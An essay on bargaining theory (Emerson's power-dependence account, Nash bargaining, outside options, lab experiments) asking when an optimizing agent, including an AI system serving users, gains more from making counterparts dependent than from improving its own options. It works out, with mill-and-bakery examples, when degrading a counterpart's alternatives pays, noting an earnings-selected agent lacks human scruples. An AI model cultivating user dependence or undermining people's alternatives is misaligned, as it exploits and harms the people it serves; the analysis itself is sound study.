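# Why an optimizing agent might make others dependent on it instead of acquiring options of its own

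## What it means to make someone dependent

When two parties deal with each other, the terms they reach depend partly on what each could do without the other. A flour mill that supplies bakeries can therefore strengthen its position by finding more customers, so that losing any one of them matters less. It can also make one bakery dependent on it, for instance by paying the only other mill in the district not to deliver there. Either move lets the mill hold out for a higher price. The extra customers are useful even if the mill never deals with that bakery again, while the bakery's dependence is useful only in dealings with that bakery. The mill also gains this second advantage by taking away the bakery's alternative.

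People, firms and states face this choice all the time, and so, at least in principle, does an AI system that serves users or trades on someone's behalf. An optimizing agent (A) is a person, firm or AI system that tends to do what serves some objective, either because it chooses to or because training has shaped it that way. Its counterpart (B) is the party it serves or bargains with, such as a customer, user, supplier or operator. An agent acquires options when it becomes able to do more, or do better, without the counterpart. It cultivates dependence when it acts so that the counterpart's alternatives to the agent become fewer or worse. The mill's owner has an instrumental incentive to make a customer captive, even if the owner doesn't enjoy having one. An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it serves a further objective, in this case profit.

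A party's fallback is what it would have without the other party, and bargaining theorists distinguish two kinds. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains them with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 of value for them to divide. Economists call this value the surplus, meaning what cooperation adds to what the parties would have without it. While they haggle, Aruna still benefits from living in the house. That benefit is her disagreement payoff, which is what a party receives while no agreement is in force, or if bargaining fails. (Muthoo's term is "inside option".) If another buyer has made her a firm offer, that offer is her outside option, which is what a party receives if it leaves for good and takes its best alternative. For a married couple, the outside option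 is divorce, and the disagreement payoff is what each spouse gets from staying married while quarrelling and refusing to do the chores.

The two need separate names because they affect bargaining differently. A pleasant house helps Aruna hold out from the first day, but a rival offer of £59,000 gains her nothing if Mohan was going to pay £60,000 anyway, because he knows she would turn the rival down.

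### Power as the other side's dependence

The classic account of how fallbacks turn into power is *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Emerson (1962). Emerson objected to ranking people by how powerful they are, because he saw power as belonging to a relationship rather than a person. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that someone "has power" is meaningless unless we specify over whom.

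Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he held that this power equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls with how available the same thing is elsewhere, taking into account what B must give up to get it there. For example, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender if he badly wants the house, and less if he can easily borrow from someone else. Emerson meant the account to cover friendship, family and treaties as well as money, and he included rewards that people get from a relationship without being aware of them.

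Power in Emerson's sense is a potential, which shows only when A demands something that B would rather not give. A supplier has power over a bakery that can buy from no one else, even if the supplier charges a fair price for years. The power also isn't confined to the domain where the need arose. In Emerson's example, one person can draw another into crime because the other depends on them for love and respect.

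Bacharach and Lawler applied Emerson's theory to pay disputes in *Power and Tactics in Bargaining* (1981). They pointed out that the quality of a party's alternatives matters and their number mostly does not, because one good alternative is enough. Emerson had also left open how to combine how much a party wants the relationship with its alternatives into a measure of dependence. In an earlier book, Bacharach and Lawler divided the value of the relationship to a party by the value of its best alternative.

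*Power Dynamics in Negotiation* (Kim, Pinkley and Fragale, 2005) uses a small example to show why dependence should not be measured as a ratio. Dealing with B is worth 110 to A, whose best alternative is worth 100. Dealing with A is worth 220 to B, whose best alternative is worth 200. The ratio of the deal's value to the best alternative is 1.1 for both, so the two should be equally powerful and split the total of 330 evenly, at 165 each. But B would never accept 165 with 200 available elsewhere. The paper's own formula uses differences, which also fit the more natural meaning of dependence as how much a party would lose if the relationship ended, given its alternatives. By that measure, A would lose 10 and B would lose 20.

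### Four ways to shift the balance

Each side's dependence has two components, so an agent can try to change four things. Kim and colleagues give the example of a job applicant facing an employer. The applicant can get an offer from another firm, dissuade other people from applying, care less about getting the job, or take classes to become a more valuable hire. More generally, A can improve its own alternatives, worsen B's, need less, or offer more. Improving its own alternatives or needing less reduces A's dependence on B, and hence B's power over A, while worsening B's alternatives or offering more increases B's dependence on A. Emerson listed the same four strategies as ways for the weaker party to restore balance.

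Worsening the other side's alternatives isn't always sabotage. When the sales staff of a shop agree to press for a raise together, the owner can no longer play one of them off against another, and Bacharach and Lawler class such a coalition as a tactic that weakens the opponent's alternatives. A trade union cultivates dependence in the sense defined above. The definition leaves open whether that is objectionable, which depends on the balance of power beforehand and on what the union does with the power it gains.

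All four moves change a relationship, which is different from exploiting it as it stands. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, distinguishes finding an alternative, which changes the balance of power, from threatening to leave, which uses an alternative one already has. An agent that drives a hard bargain with a customer who happens to have no other supplier has used the customer's dependence without creating or increasing it.

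### Better service and worse alternatives

Offering more and worsening the alternatives both make B more dependent, and Emerson's definition does not distinguish between them. Suppose buying from the mill is worth £100 a week to the bakery after it has paid for the flour, and buying from the next-best supplier would be worth £80. The bakery's dependence is £20. If the mill starts delivering before dawn and this raises the value of buying from it to £110, dependence rises to £30. If the mill instead gets the other supplier to drop the bakery, so that the best remaining alternative is worth £70, dependence also rises to £30.

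The mill's power has grown by the same amount in both cases, but after the better deliveries the bakery can still leave for an arrangement worth £80, as it could before. After the interference it can leave only for one worth £70. That is a loss even if the bakery never meant to leave, because the mill can now raise its price further before leaving becomes worthwhile.

We can test this by comparing what B could do without A before and after A acted. Many real cases are mixed. The rival mill may close because every bakery preferred the better one, or a baker who once ground his own grain may forget how after years of buying good flour. In both cases B's fallback shrinks even though nobody attacked it. B has given something up in exchange for better service, which may be a good trade if B saw the loss coming and would have agreed to it.

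B may want A's product more because the product improved, because A talked it up, or because B has formed a habit that is unpleasant to break. In Emerson's definition, "motivational investment" covers all three. But if B would now be worse off without the product than before ever trying it, B has lost part of a fallback. On this test, cultivating a craving therefore counts as worsening B's alternatives rather than as offering better service.

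### Dependent but not powerless

An agent that makes another party dependent wants something from that party, which limits how far it can sensibly go. If a mill drives a bakery into bankruptcy, the baker still badly needs flour and cannot get it anywhere else, and can no longer pay for it. By Emerson's definition, the baker is as dependent as anyone could be, but this dependence is worthless to the mill because the baker has nothing left to concede.

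Each side can also have power over the other. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, and it doesn't fall just because B becomes more dependent on A. Bacharach and Lawler therefore distinguish relative power, the ratio between the two sides' power, from total power, their sum. A ratio of two to one can mean 4 units against 2, or 10 against 5, and the weaker side in the second case has more power than the stronger side in the first. Lawler gives the example of two countries that become each other's only source of some valued commodity. Each gains power over the other, but the balance between them need not change. Measures of power that count only what one agent could achieve by itself do not capture these gains.

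Dependence can even make a deal possible. In bargaining experiments that Lawler reviews, pairs usually reached agreement more than half the time when both sides could expect only a poor deal elsewhere, with rates such as 63 and 75 percent. When both had good alternatives, the rates were more like 13 and 19 percent. These were laboratory bargains between strangers, each representing an imaginary group. Both sides were also equally dependent in this comparison, so the result does not carry over to an agent that makes only the other side dependent. It does show that a dependent party can still have plenty to bargain with.

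Dependence also differs from exposure to force. Lawler separates the loss of a benefit from the harm of retaliation, in which one side damages things that were never part of the bargain. A bakery loses a benefit when a mill stops selling to it, but if the mill owner has the bakery's windows broken, that is retaliation. A makes B dependent by increasing what B would lose by going without A. Disabling B so that it can no longer act at all makes sense if A wants B out of the way, but very little sense if A wants B's money, work or cooperation.

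### Gaining from dependence, acting on it, and drifting into it

An agent that would gain from B's dependence will not necessarily try to produce it, and B can become dependent without anyone having intended it.

If making someone dependent would raise A's payoff, A has an instrumental incentive to do it, but it does not follow that A will try or succeed. Lawler treats having the capacity to influence someone, using it and succeeding as separate stages. A union may have a large strike fund, decide whether to call a strike, and then win the raise or not. Kim and colleagues add perception, because negotiators act on the power they believe each side has, and an employer often does not know what other offers a candidate has. Kim and colleagues also predict that people try to change the balance of power mainly when they think they are the weaker side. If so, the agents best able to make others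 dependent would often not try to.

Bacharach and Lawler ran an experiment that bears on the gap between having an incentive and acting on it. They had 528 undergraduates read about a clothing-store salesperson who wanted a raise. Different versions of the story gave the employee a 10 or 90 percent chance of finding a better job, gave the employer a 10 or 90 percent chance of finding an equally qualified replacement, and varied how much the raise mattered to each side. The students then rated, on a nine-point scale, how likely the employee was to use various tactics.

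The employee's own prospects made a large difference. The rating for a threat to quit went from 2.66 when other jobs were scarce to 4.91 when they were plentiful. Organizing the other sales staff would deprive the employer of alternatives, so the researchers expected this tactic to look more attractive when the employer could easily replace people. Ease of replacement had no effect, with ratings of 4.83 when replacements were scarce and 4.73 when they were plentiful. The students based their predictions of what a bargainer would do on that bargainer's own dependence and took almost no account of the opponent's.

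These were guesses about a character in a story, so they are evidence of how people expect others to bargain, but only weak evidence of how people actually bargain. Still, they are a reason not to assume that anyone who could profit from weakening the other side's alternatives will think of doing it. An AI system might be more or less likely than a student to notice that opportunity, and we can only find out by observing its behavior.

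Dependence can also grow without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns as equals. A third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends one of them, giving that child an alternative the other lacks. Emerson expected the child with two friends to gradually dominate the child with one, who would say yes more often, perhaps without any of the three understanding why.

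The children's case arose by accident, from who happened to move in next door. Selection can produce the same outcome more reliably. Suppose a company tries several versions of a product and keeps whichever one brings customers back most often. If that version is also the one that leaves customers least able to manage without it, dependence will grow with each round of testing, although no one at the company wanted it and the product itself has no plans.

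## How one side's weaker fallback raises the other side's share

The terms on which two agents would settle determine what one gains from the other's dependence. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for working out those terms from the agreements open to the parties and what each would have without an agreement. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) follow Nash in assuming that both parties are highly rational, that each knows exactly how much it values any outcome, and that the two are equally skilled at bargaining. Under these assumptions, any advantage must come from a party's situation.

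### Dividing the gain from an agreement

Suppose the mill (A) and a bakery (B) can earn £100 a week between them if they agree on a price for flour. The price determines how they share the money, so any pair of payoffs that adds up to £100 or less is a feasible agreement. Until they agree, the mill sells flour by the bag to households and makes £20 a week, while the bakery buys its flour in shops and makes £40. These disagreement payoffs, written (20, 40), are the disagreement point.

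Neither side will accept less than its disagreement payoff, so the mill must end up with something between £20 and £60. To choose within that range, Nash's rule takes each party's gain over its disagreement payoff, multiplies the two gains, and picks the agreement with the largest product:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is what a party gets from the agreement and d is its disagreement payoff. If the mill got £45 and the bakery £55, their gains would be £25 and £15, and the product would be 375. If the mill got £40 and the bakery £60, each would gain £20 and the product would be 400, which is the largest that any division can give.

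The general formula follows from a fact about multiplication. However the parties divide the money, their gains add up to the surplus, S − d_A − d_B, where S is the total value of cooperating. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, and for A this comes to

u_A = d_A + (S − d_A − d_B)/2 = (S + d_A − d_B)/2

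Now suppose the mill persuades the shops to limit what they sell to the bakery, and the bakery's disagreement payoff falls from £40 to £20. The surplus grows to £60, and the mill gets £20 plus half of that, which is £50 instead of £40. The mill could also leave the bakery alone and find better customers among the households, raising its own disagreement payoff from £20 to £40. The surplus then shrinks to £20, and the mill again gets £50. A pound off the bakery's disagreement payoff is worth 50 pence to the mill, and so is a pound added to the mill's own. (The figure is 50 pence because the two have equal bargaining weights.)

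In both cases the two still earn £100 together, so the mill's extra £10 comes out of the bakery's pocket.

Nash listed properties that a reasonable bargaining rule should have and proved that only maximizing the product satisfies them all. No other agreement should make one party better off without making another worse off, and parties in identical positions should get the same. The outcome should not depend on the units used to measure payoffs. It should also stay the same if an agreement that nobody would have chosen becomes impossible. People have disputed some of these properties, especially the last, and proposed other rules. But Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) point out in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that all the well-known rules give the same answer when the parties are dividing money and don't mind risk, so in that case the effect of a weaker fallback doesn't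 depend on Nash's particular list.

### When payoffs do not trade one for one

The mill and the bakery can move a pound from one to the other by changing the price, but not every bargain allows such an even transfer. If the mill can please the bakery only by delivering earlier in the night, each extra hour may be harder on the mill and less useful to the bakery than the last. Even then, a weaker fallback for B helps A, or at least doesn't hurt it, as long as the possible agreements stay the same.

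The Nash rule picks the agreement at which B's gain divided by A's gain equals the amount B would have to give up for A to get one more unit. If B's disagreement payoff falls, B's gain from that same agreement grows, and the ratio becomes larger than that amount. Moving the agreement in A's favor restores the equality, because it reduces B's gain, increases A's, and raises the amount B must give up for each further unit A gets. If that amount jumps abruptly at the original agreement, the agreement may stay where it was, but it never moves against A.

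Economists call a bargaining rule monotonic in the disagreement point if raising a party's disagreement payoff never reduces what that party gets. When two parties share everything there is to share, this also means that lowering one party's disagreement payoff never reduces what the other gets. Both results assume that the possible agreements stay the same. If losing access to the shops also made the bakery a worse business to supply, S would fall as well, and the mill could lose more from the smaller total than it gained from the larger share.

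### Threats chosen before the bargaining

So far, both sides have taken the disagreement point as given. In Nash's later model (1953), each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two commitments together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain as before.

When A and B are dividing money, A's payoff depends on d_A − d_B, the difference between their disagreement payoffs. A therefore gains from a threat that would hurt both sides if it would hurt B more. Suppose the mill can commit to paying the shops to turn the bakery away if the talks fail, which would cost the mill £5 and the bakery £25. The bakery can commit to organizing a boycott of the mill's household flour, which would cost the bakery £5 and the mill £15. Each cell below gives the disagreement point (the mill's payoff first), then the mill's payoff from the agreement.

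| | Bakery makes no threat | Bakery threatens a boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Mill makes no threat | (20, 40): mill gets £40 | (5, 35): mill gets £35 |
| Mill threatens to pay the shops | (15, 15): mill gets £50 | (0, 10): mill gets £45 |

The mill's threat gets it £10 more, and the bakery's threat leaves the mill with £5 less, whatever the other party does. Both therefore threaten, and the mill ends up with £45. Their interests are directly opposed at this stage, since any threat that improves the agreement for one party worsens it for the other. Nash proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of threats that neither party would want to change, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

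If both sides are as rational as Nash assumed, they settle and neither carries out its threat. But if the talks failed by some mistake, the two sides would now have £10 between them, instead of the £60 they would have had before anyone made a threat.

The threats also have to be binding, as Binmore and colleagues stress. Once the talks had failed, the mill would have no reason to spend £5 on hurting the bakery, and a bakery that foresaw this would ignore the threat. To make the threat binding, the mill would need something like a signed contract with the shops. Cultivating dependence is simpler in this respect, because if the shops have already stopped selling to the bakery, the mill doesn't have to convince anyone of what it would do.

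### Outside options that change nothing

The bakery can use shop flour while it bargains with the mill, so what it earns that way is its disagreement payoff. A contract with another mill is an outside option, because taking it would end the bargaining. Economists have often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, particularly in studies of wages. Modeling the bargaining process shows why this can badly overstate how much outside options matter.

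The usual way to include it is a game of alternating offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed in 1982. One party proposes a division. If the other refuses, it makes the next proposal, and they take turns until one accepts. Both lose from delay. Suppose they have £100 to divide, get nothing while they argue, and value a pound received one round later at 90 pence today.

Let x be the amount a party can keep when it proposes. If the bakery refuses the mill's offer, it proposes next round and can keep x then, which is worth 0.9x now. The mill must therefore offer 0.9x and can keep the rest, so x = 100 − 0.9x. This gives about £52.60 for the mill and £47.40 for the bakery. The mill's small advantage comes from proposing first, and it shrinks as the time between offers shortens. If a pound next round is worth 99 pence now, the split is about £50.25 to £49.75. With very rapid offers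 it approaches £50 each, which is also Nash's solution for a disagreement point of (0, 0).

Now suppose the bakery has an offer from another mill, which it can take up after refusing any proposal. If that offer is worth £40, the bakery would rather stay and make a counter-proposal worth nearly £50. The mill knows this, so a threat to leave doesn't raise the bakery's share. If the offer is worth £60, the bakery would leave, so the mill has to give it £60 and keep £40. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option affects the agreement only if it is worth more than its holder would get anyway. This is why the rival offer of £59,000 in Muthoo's house sale gained the seller nothing.

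For an agent that could damage a counterpart's outside option, the gain depends on where the damage starts:

- Cutting the bakery's outside option from £40 to nothing gains the mill nothing, because the bakery gets £50 either way.
- Cutting it from £70 to £60 gains the mill £10, because its own payoff rises from £30 to £40.
- Cutting it from £60 to nothing also gains £10, all of it from the first £10 of damage.

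While the other side's alternative is worth more than £50, then, each pound the mill takes off its value gains the mill a full pound, twice what it would gain by lowering a disagreement payoff by the same amount. Reducing the alternative below £50 gains the mill nothing. An agent that understood this would leave alone any alternative worth less than £50 and reduce a better one only to £50.

The threshold is whatever the party would get from bargaining without the outside option. That depends on the disagreement payoffs, so it isn't always half the total. With the original disagreement point of (20, 40), the bakery would get £60, so an offer of £55 from the other mill would make no difference. If the first mill gets the shops to limit their sales and the bakery's disagreement payoff falls to £20, bargaining without the other mill's offer would give the bakery only £50. The offer, which was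 irrelevant before, now lets the bakery insist on £55, so the first mill gains £5 from its interference instead of £10.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle against the conventional method by having people bargain when one of them had somewhere else to go. The conventional method puts the outside option into Nash's formula, so someone with an outside option of £40 would get £70 out of £100. Under the outside option principle, that person would get £50, as if the option didn't exist. The principle did well compared with the conventional formula. The choice between them affects estimates of how much an agent could gain by isolating a counterpart, because under the conventional formula the agent gains by removing any alternative, however poor.

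### Which alternatives count

An alternative can count fully, partly or not at all in a bargain, depending on what might make the counterpart resort to it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons why parties settle. They may be impatient, so that they lose something with every day of argument, or they may fear that the talks will collapse for reasons outside their control. Both versions of the game lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle in any one round is very small, but with different disagreement points.

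The disagreement point is what the parties have while they argue if impatience drives them to settle, and what they would have after a collapse if the risk of collapse does. Suppose that after a collapse the bakery would make £40 with the other mill and the first mill would get nothing. If only the risk of collapse matters, the disagreement point is (0, 40) and the first mill gets £30. It could raise this to £50 by ruining the bakery's prospects at the other mill. If only impatience matters and both get nothing while they argue, the first mill already gets £50 and would gain nothing by ruining those prospects.

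Most real negotiations involve both impatience and a risk of collapse. The survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein gives a formula that multiplies the value of a party's position after a collapse by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. If the two rates are equal, £40 after a collapse counts as £20. If both parties are equally impatient, the first mill would then get £40, and would gain another £10 by ruining the bakery's other prospects. An agent has more reason to weaken its counterpart's alternatives when talks are more likely to collapse, even if the counterpart would never choose to leave.

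Which case applies depends on what would happen after a refusal. If the two parties would keep negotiating, what matters is how each gets by in the meantime, along with any alternative good enough to leave for. In a strike, the workers get by on strike pay and the firm on sales from stock. An employer who wants a cheaper settlement would gain by draining the union's strike fund, but not by closing off jobs elsewhere that pay less than the settlement would. If a refusal ends the negotiation for good, as when both sides submit a single final demand, each party falls back on its alternatives elsewhere, so those alternatives belong in Nash's formula.

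When delay costs each side a fixed sum per round, those costs can determine almost the entire split. Suppose the mill and the bakery are dividing £100, the mill proposes first, and each round of delay costs the mill £2 and the bakery £1. In the equilibrium that Binmore and colleagues report, the mill gets only £1. If something raises the bakery's cost to £3 a round, the mill gets the whole £100. Few real negotiations are that lopsided, since people rarely calculate as exhaustively as the result requires. Still, the result is a reason to look first at how well a counterpart can afford to wait when assessing where it is vulnerable.

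The outcome also depends on who can leave and when. In the alternating-offers game above, only the party that has just refused an offer can leave, like a customer walking away from a market stall, so the other side has already had a chance to offer enough. Over the telephone, a party could instead make an offer and hang up as soon as it heard a refusal, which may make "This is my last offer" a credible threat. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared the two arrangements in the laboratory. In theory, the first proposer gets much more when it can also leave after its offer is refused, because the other side can no longer profit from threatening to delay. The results fitted this prediction once Sloof allowed for a sizable share of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes.

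Given these findings, the outside option principle applies less widely than its name suggests. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that small changes in the rules can alter the result, and they found it worrying that another well-known analysis of a similar game reached very different conclusions about outside options. The principle is most reliable for face-to-face haggling that either side can continue after a refusal. An agent able to set the rules might gain more by making itself the party that can walk away than by worsening others' alternatives.

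### What happens when people bargain

Nash's formula predicts that you will get 50 pence more for each pound added to your disagreement payoff, and 50 pence less for each pound added to your opponent's. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with people who bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. In each round a computer drew the two disagreement payoffs at random, from 5 to 45 percent of the total to be divided, and showed both people all the figures.

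Some subjects played a demand game, in which both players named an amount simultaneously and got only their disagreement payoffs if the amounts added up to more than the total. Others bargained freely, exchanging proposals until time ran out. In the demand game, adding a pound to a subject's own disagreement payoff changed the result by about 20 pence, and adding a pound to the opponent's changed it by slightly less. With free bargaining, both effects were about 30 pence. Overall, subjects responded about half as much as predicted. The response stayed weak as subjects gained experience in later rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference.

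Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion cannot explain the result, although a cautious person might settle for less to avoid ending up with only their fallback. In the standard models, the two effects together should be at least as large for risk-averse people as for people who don't mind risk. A model in which people make random mistakes had mixed success. A simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets could explain the main results. In that model, someone with a strong fallback doesn't take full advantage of it, and someone with a weak one resists a very unequal deal.

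The bakery example shows how a concern for equality could halve the effect. With disagreement payoffs of £20 for the mill and £40 for the bakery, Nash's formula gives the mill £40 and the bakery £60. If the two sides settle halfway between that split and an even one, the mill gets £45 and the bakery £55. When the bakery's disagreement payoff falls to £20, the formula itself gives an even split, so a concern for equality no longer changes the result. The mill therefore gains £5 from the bakery's weaker fallback, instead of the £10 it would gain under the formula alone.

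In their 2017 paper, Anbarci and Feltovich studied what happens when an even split would cost one side money. They had 176 people in Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Each person earned a disagreement payoff, the amount they would get if the pair failed to agree, at 15 pence for each string of letters they converted into numbers. Half of them got shorter strings, which made the task easier. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person earned a disagreement payoff of more than £5 and so would have been better off with no agreement than with an even split.

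Even splits were much less common when one side's disagreement payoff exceeded £5. They made up 8 percent of agreements in free bargaining and 5 percent in the demand game, compared with 42 and 54 percent when neither payoff exceeded £5. People seem willing to give up part of a possible gain for an even split, but few will take an actual loss for it. The paper leaves open whether they find 50–50 fair or merely easy to agree on, and either explanation fits the drop.

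The restraint may be stronger between people who can see each other. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which pairs bargained face to face and signed their agreement together. One person could usually have taken about 80 percent of the money without an agreement, but many pairs still split it evenly.

The table uses the 2017 results to estimate roughly how much A would gain if the disagreement payoff of B, a human counterpart, fell by £20 out of a total of £100. The estimate is based on the response Anbarci and Feltovich measured among pairs who reached agreement, and assumes people respond equally to their own payoff and their opponent's.

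| Situation | Share of the predicted response | A's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's formula | 100% | £10.00 |
| Single simultaneous demands, neither side's payoff above half | 25% | £2.50 |
| Free bargaining, neither side's payoff above half | 68% | £6.80 |
| Single simultaneous demands, one side's payoff above half | 72% | £7.20 |
| Free bargaining, one side's payoff above half | 87% | £8.70 |

The assumption of equal responses is reasonable for free bargaining, where the two measured effects were close, at 27 pence in the pound for a subject's own payoff and 33 pence for the opponent's. It is less certain for the demand game. Across all demands in that game, the effect of the opponent's payoff was only about 10 pence, which was not clearly different from zero but also not clearly smaller than the effect of a subject's own payoff. People may focus more on their own position when they have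 to guess what the other will demand. That would fit Bacharach and Lawler's study, in which students took little notice of how easily the employer in the story could find replacements.

Against people, the incentive to weaken the other side's fallback is real but usually smaller than theory predicts. Suppose the mill would have to pay £6 a week to keep the bakery out of the shops. Under Nash's formula, this would earn the mill £10 a week, more than it pays. With the halved response of the 2013 experiment, it would earn £5, less than it pays. The shortfall is smallest when one side already has a strong position. An agent whose own disagreement payoff exceeds half the total can expect almost the full reward for further weakening a weak counterpart.

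Part of the discount may also come from the stronger side's scruples, since both bargainers in these experiments were human. An agent selected purely for how much it earns would not have this reason to spare its counterpart, so only the counterpart's resistance would reduce its share. The experiments do not separate the effects of scruples and resistance. They also do not show how people respond to someone who has deliberately worsened their position, because chance or a typing task set the payoffs and no subject could lower another's.

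People responded too little to both their own and their opponents' disagreement payoffs, and in free bargaining the shortfall was about the same for each. A mill's bargaining gain from finding better customers would have shrunk too. So the weak response does not by itself make cultivating dependence worse than acquiring options.

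## When weakening the other side pays more than strengthening oneself

When the mill and the bakery have equal bargaining weights, the mill gains as much from a pound off the bakery's disagreement payoff as from a pound added to its own. Unequal weights break this tie. The bargaining weight (p) is the fraction of the surplus that goes to A, and it enters Nash's rule as an exponent. Instead of the plain product of the two gains, the weighted rule maximizes

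(u_A − d_A)^p × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − p)

The two gains still add up to the surplus, and this product is largest when they stand in the ratio p to 1 − p. A therefore receives

u_A = d_A + p(S − d_A − d_B)

or, with the terms collected,

u_A = (1 − p)d_A − p d_B + pS

Raising A's disagreement payoff by a pound gains A only 1 − p pounds, because it also shrinks the surplus by a pound, of which A would have received p. Lowering B's disagreement payoff by a pound adds a pound to the surplus, and A gets p of it. Weakening B therefore pays better whenever p is more than one half.

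Suppose the mill's weight is 0.8, there is £100 to divide, and the disagreement payoffs are the original £20 and £40. The table shows the effect of a £10 change.

| Change | Mill gets | Bakery gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | £52 | £48 |
| Bakery's disagreement payoff falls to £30 | £60 | £40 |
| Mill's disagreement payoff rises to £30 | £54 | £46 |
| Total value of cooperating rises to £110 | £60 | £50 |

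With a weight of 0.2, the order reverses. The mill starts at £28 and gains £2 from weakening the bakery, but £8 from finding better customers.

A strong bargainer already gets most of the surplus, so a better fallback mostly replaces money it would have received anyway. It cannot bargain away the other side's fallback. At p = 1, the mill takes everything except the bakery's £40, so better household customers are worth nothing to it unless they raise its own fallback above £60. Brandenburger and Stuart similarly show in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, a firm cannot capture more than its "added value", the difference it makes to the total. The mill's added value is £60, since the bakery makes £40 without it. The mill can raise this limit by offering the bakery more or by worsening the bakery's alternatives, but not by selling more flour to households.

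Patience is one source of bargaining weight. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2002) explain in *Book Review of "Bargaining Theory with Applications"* that when offers follow each other quickly, the shares in the alternating-offers game depend only on how fast each side discounts the future relative to the other. A weight of 0.8 for the mill means that the bakery discounts the future four times as fast as the mill does. Muthoo gives the example of people who have been out of work for a long time and will accept almost any wage. If A's weight comes from the other side's impatience, A gains most by removing the alternatives of people who are least able to wait.

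There is little evidence for this. Anbarci and Feltovich gave neither side a built-in advantage, so their experiments don't show whether extra weight makes the other side's fallback matter more. They describe an experiment by Kahn and Murnighan that varied patience, the risk of collapse, outside options and who moved first. Depending on the measure, outcomes shifted by 48 to 88 percent of the predicted amount. So among people, being more patient probably gives a side less extra weight than the theory implies.

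The exponent in Nash's rule equals A's share of the money only if both sides value each extra pound equally. *How to Add Apples and Pears* shows that, in general, the weights can serve as shares only if the two gains are in comparable units. For example, if neither side has a fallback and the mill owner's satisfaction grows with the square root of money, an exponent of 0.8 gives the mill two-thirds of the money. Below, p always means the share of the money.

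### Better service and interference pay the same

The last row of the table matches the second for the mill, which gains p from a pound added to the total value or a pound taken off the bakery's fallback. If earlier deliveries would make the partnership worth £10 more, the mill gains £8 from them. It also gains £8 by getting the shops to cut the bakery's fallback by £10. The bakery ends up with £50 in the first case and £40 in the second, but this difference doesn't affect the mill's payoff.

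*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example of the same thing for equal weights. Two hot-dog vendors can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Together they earn the most, $680 a day, when the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, and they earn $300 and $100. Kalai and Kalai divide the problem into a cooperative part, in which each vendor gets half the best total, and a competitive part, which depends only on the difference between their payoffs. The first vendor gets $340 plus half of the $200 difference at the beach, or $440, and the second gets $340 minus the same amount, or $240.

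Now suppose the first vendor can change one amount by $20 in its favor. It could earn $20 more at the crowded beach, make the second vendor earn $20 less there, or add $20 to what the joint plan brings in. Each change is worth $10 to the first vendor.

The mill's choice between better service and interference depends only on what each costs. Suppose earlier deliveries would cost it £6 a week, and interfering by paying the shops would cost £5. If it spends the money before bargaining, it clears £2 a week from the deliveries or £3 from the interference, so it chooses interference. That leaves the two businesses together £5 a week worse off, whereas the deliveries would have left them £4 better off.

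The choice can change if the deliveries are part of the deal. They add £10 of value and cost £6, so the total rises by £4, and the mill gets 80 percent of that, or £3.20. This is more than the £3 from interference, because the bakery now bears part of the delivery cost through the price. An agent therefore has more reason to improve its service when it can include the improvement in the deal than when it must pay for it before bargaining.

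Sometimes a single act both raises the total value and weakens the other side. The economists Inderst and Wey study a supplier whose buyers compete with one another. If the mill improves its flour for every bakery in town, a bakery that left would face stronger rivals, so its best alternative would be worth less. Inderst and Wey find that this effect gives the supplier more reason to cut its costs or improve its product. If better flour raised the total value by £10 and lowered the bakery's fallback by £5, the mill would gain £12, instead of the £8 it would gain if the fallback stayed the same. The bakery would get £46, which is £2 less than before, despite the better flour.

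### When the talks may fail

So far the two sides have been certain to agree. Let q be the probability that the talks fail for good and leave each side with only its fallback. A's expected payoff is then

q d_A + (1 − q)[d_A + p(S − d_A − d_B)]

A pound added to A's own fallback is now worth q + (1 − q)(1 − p), because A keeps the whole pound if the talks fail. A pound off B's fallback is worth (1 − q)p, because B's weakness earns A nothing without a deal. The two values always add up to one pound, so weakening B is the better route only when (1 − q)p is more than one half, or

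q < 1 − 1/(2p)

At p = 0.8 the limit is 0.375. At p = 0.5 the limit is zero, so weakening B is never better than strengthening oneself, and is equally good only if agreement is certain.

| Mill's weight | Chance that talks fail | Value of £1 added to mill's fallback | Value of £1 off bakery's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50p | 50p |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60p | 40p |
| 0.5 | 38% | 69p | 31p |
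| 0.8 | 0% | 20p | 80p |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36p | 64p |
| 0.8 | 38% | 50.4p | 49.6p |

The failure rates of 20 percent for free bargaining and 38 percent for single simultaneous demands come from Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment. The subjects were strangers who could not talk and had at most two minutes to agree. A mill and a bakery that have dealt with each other for years would presumably fail to agree less often, which strengthens the case for weakening the bakery.

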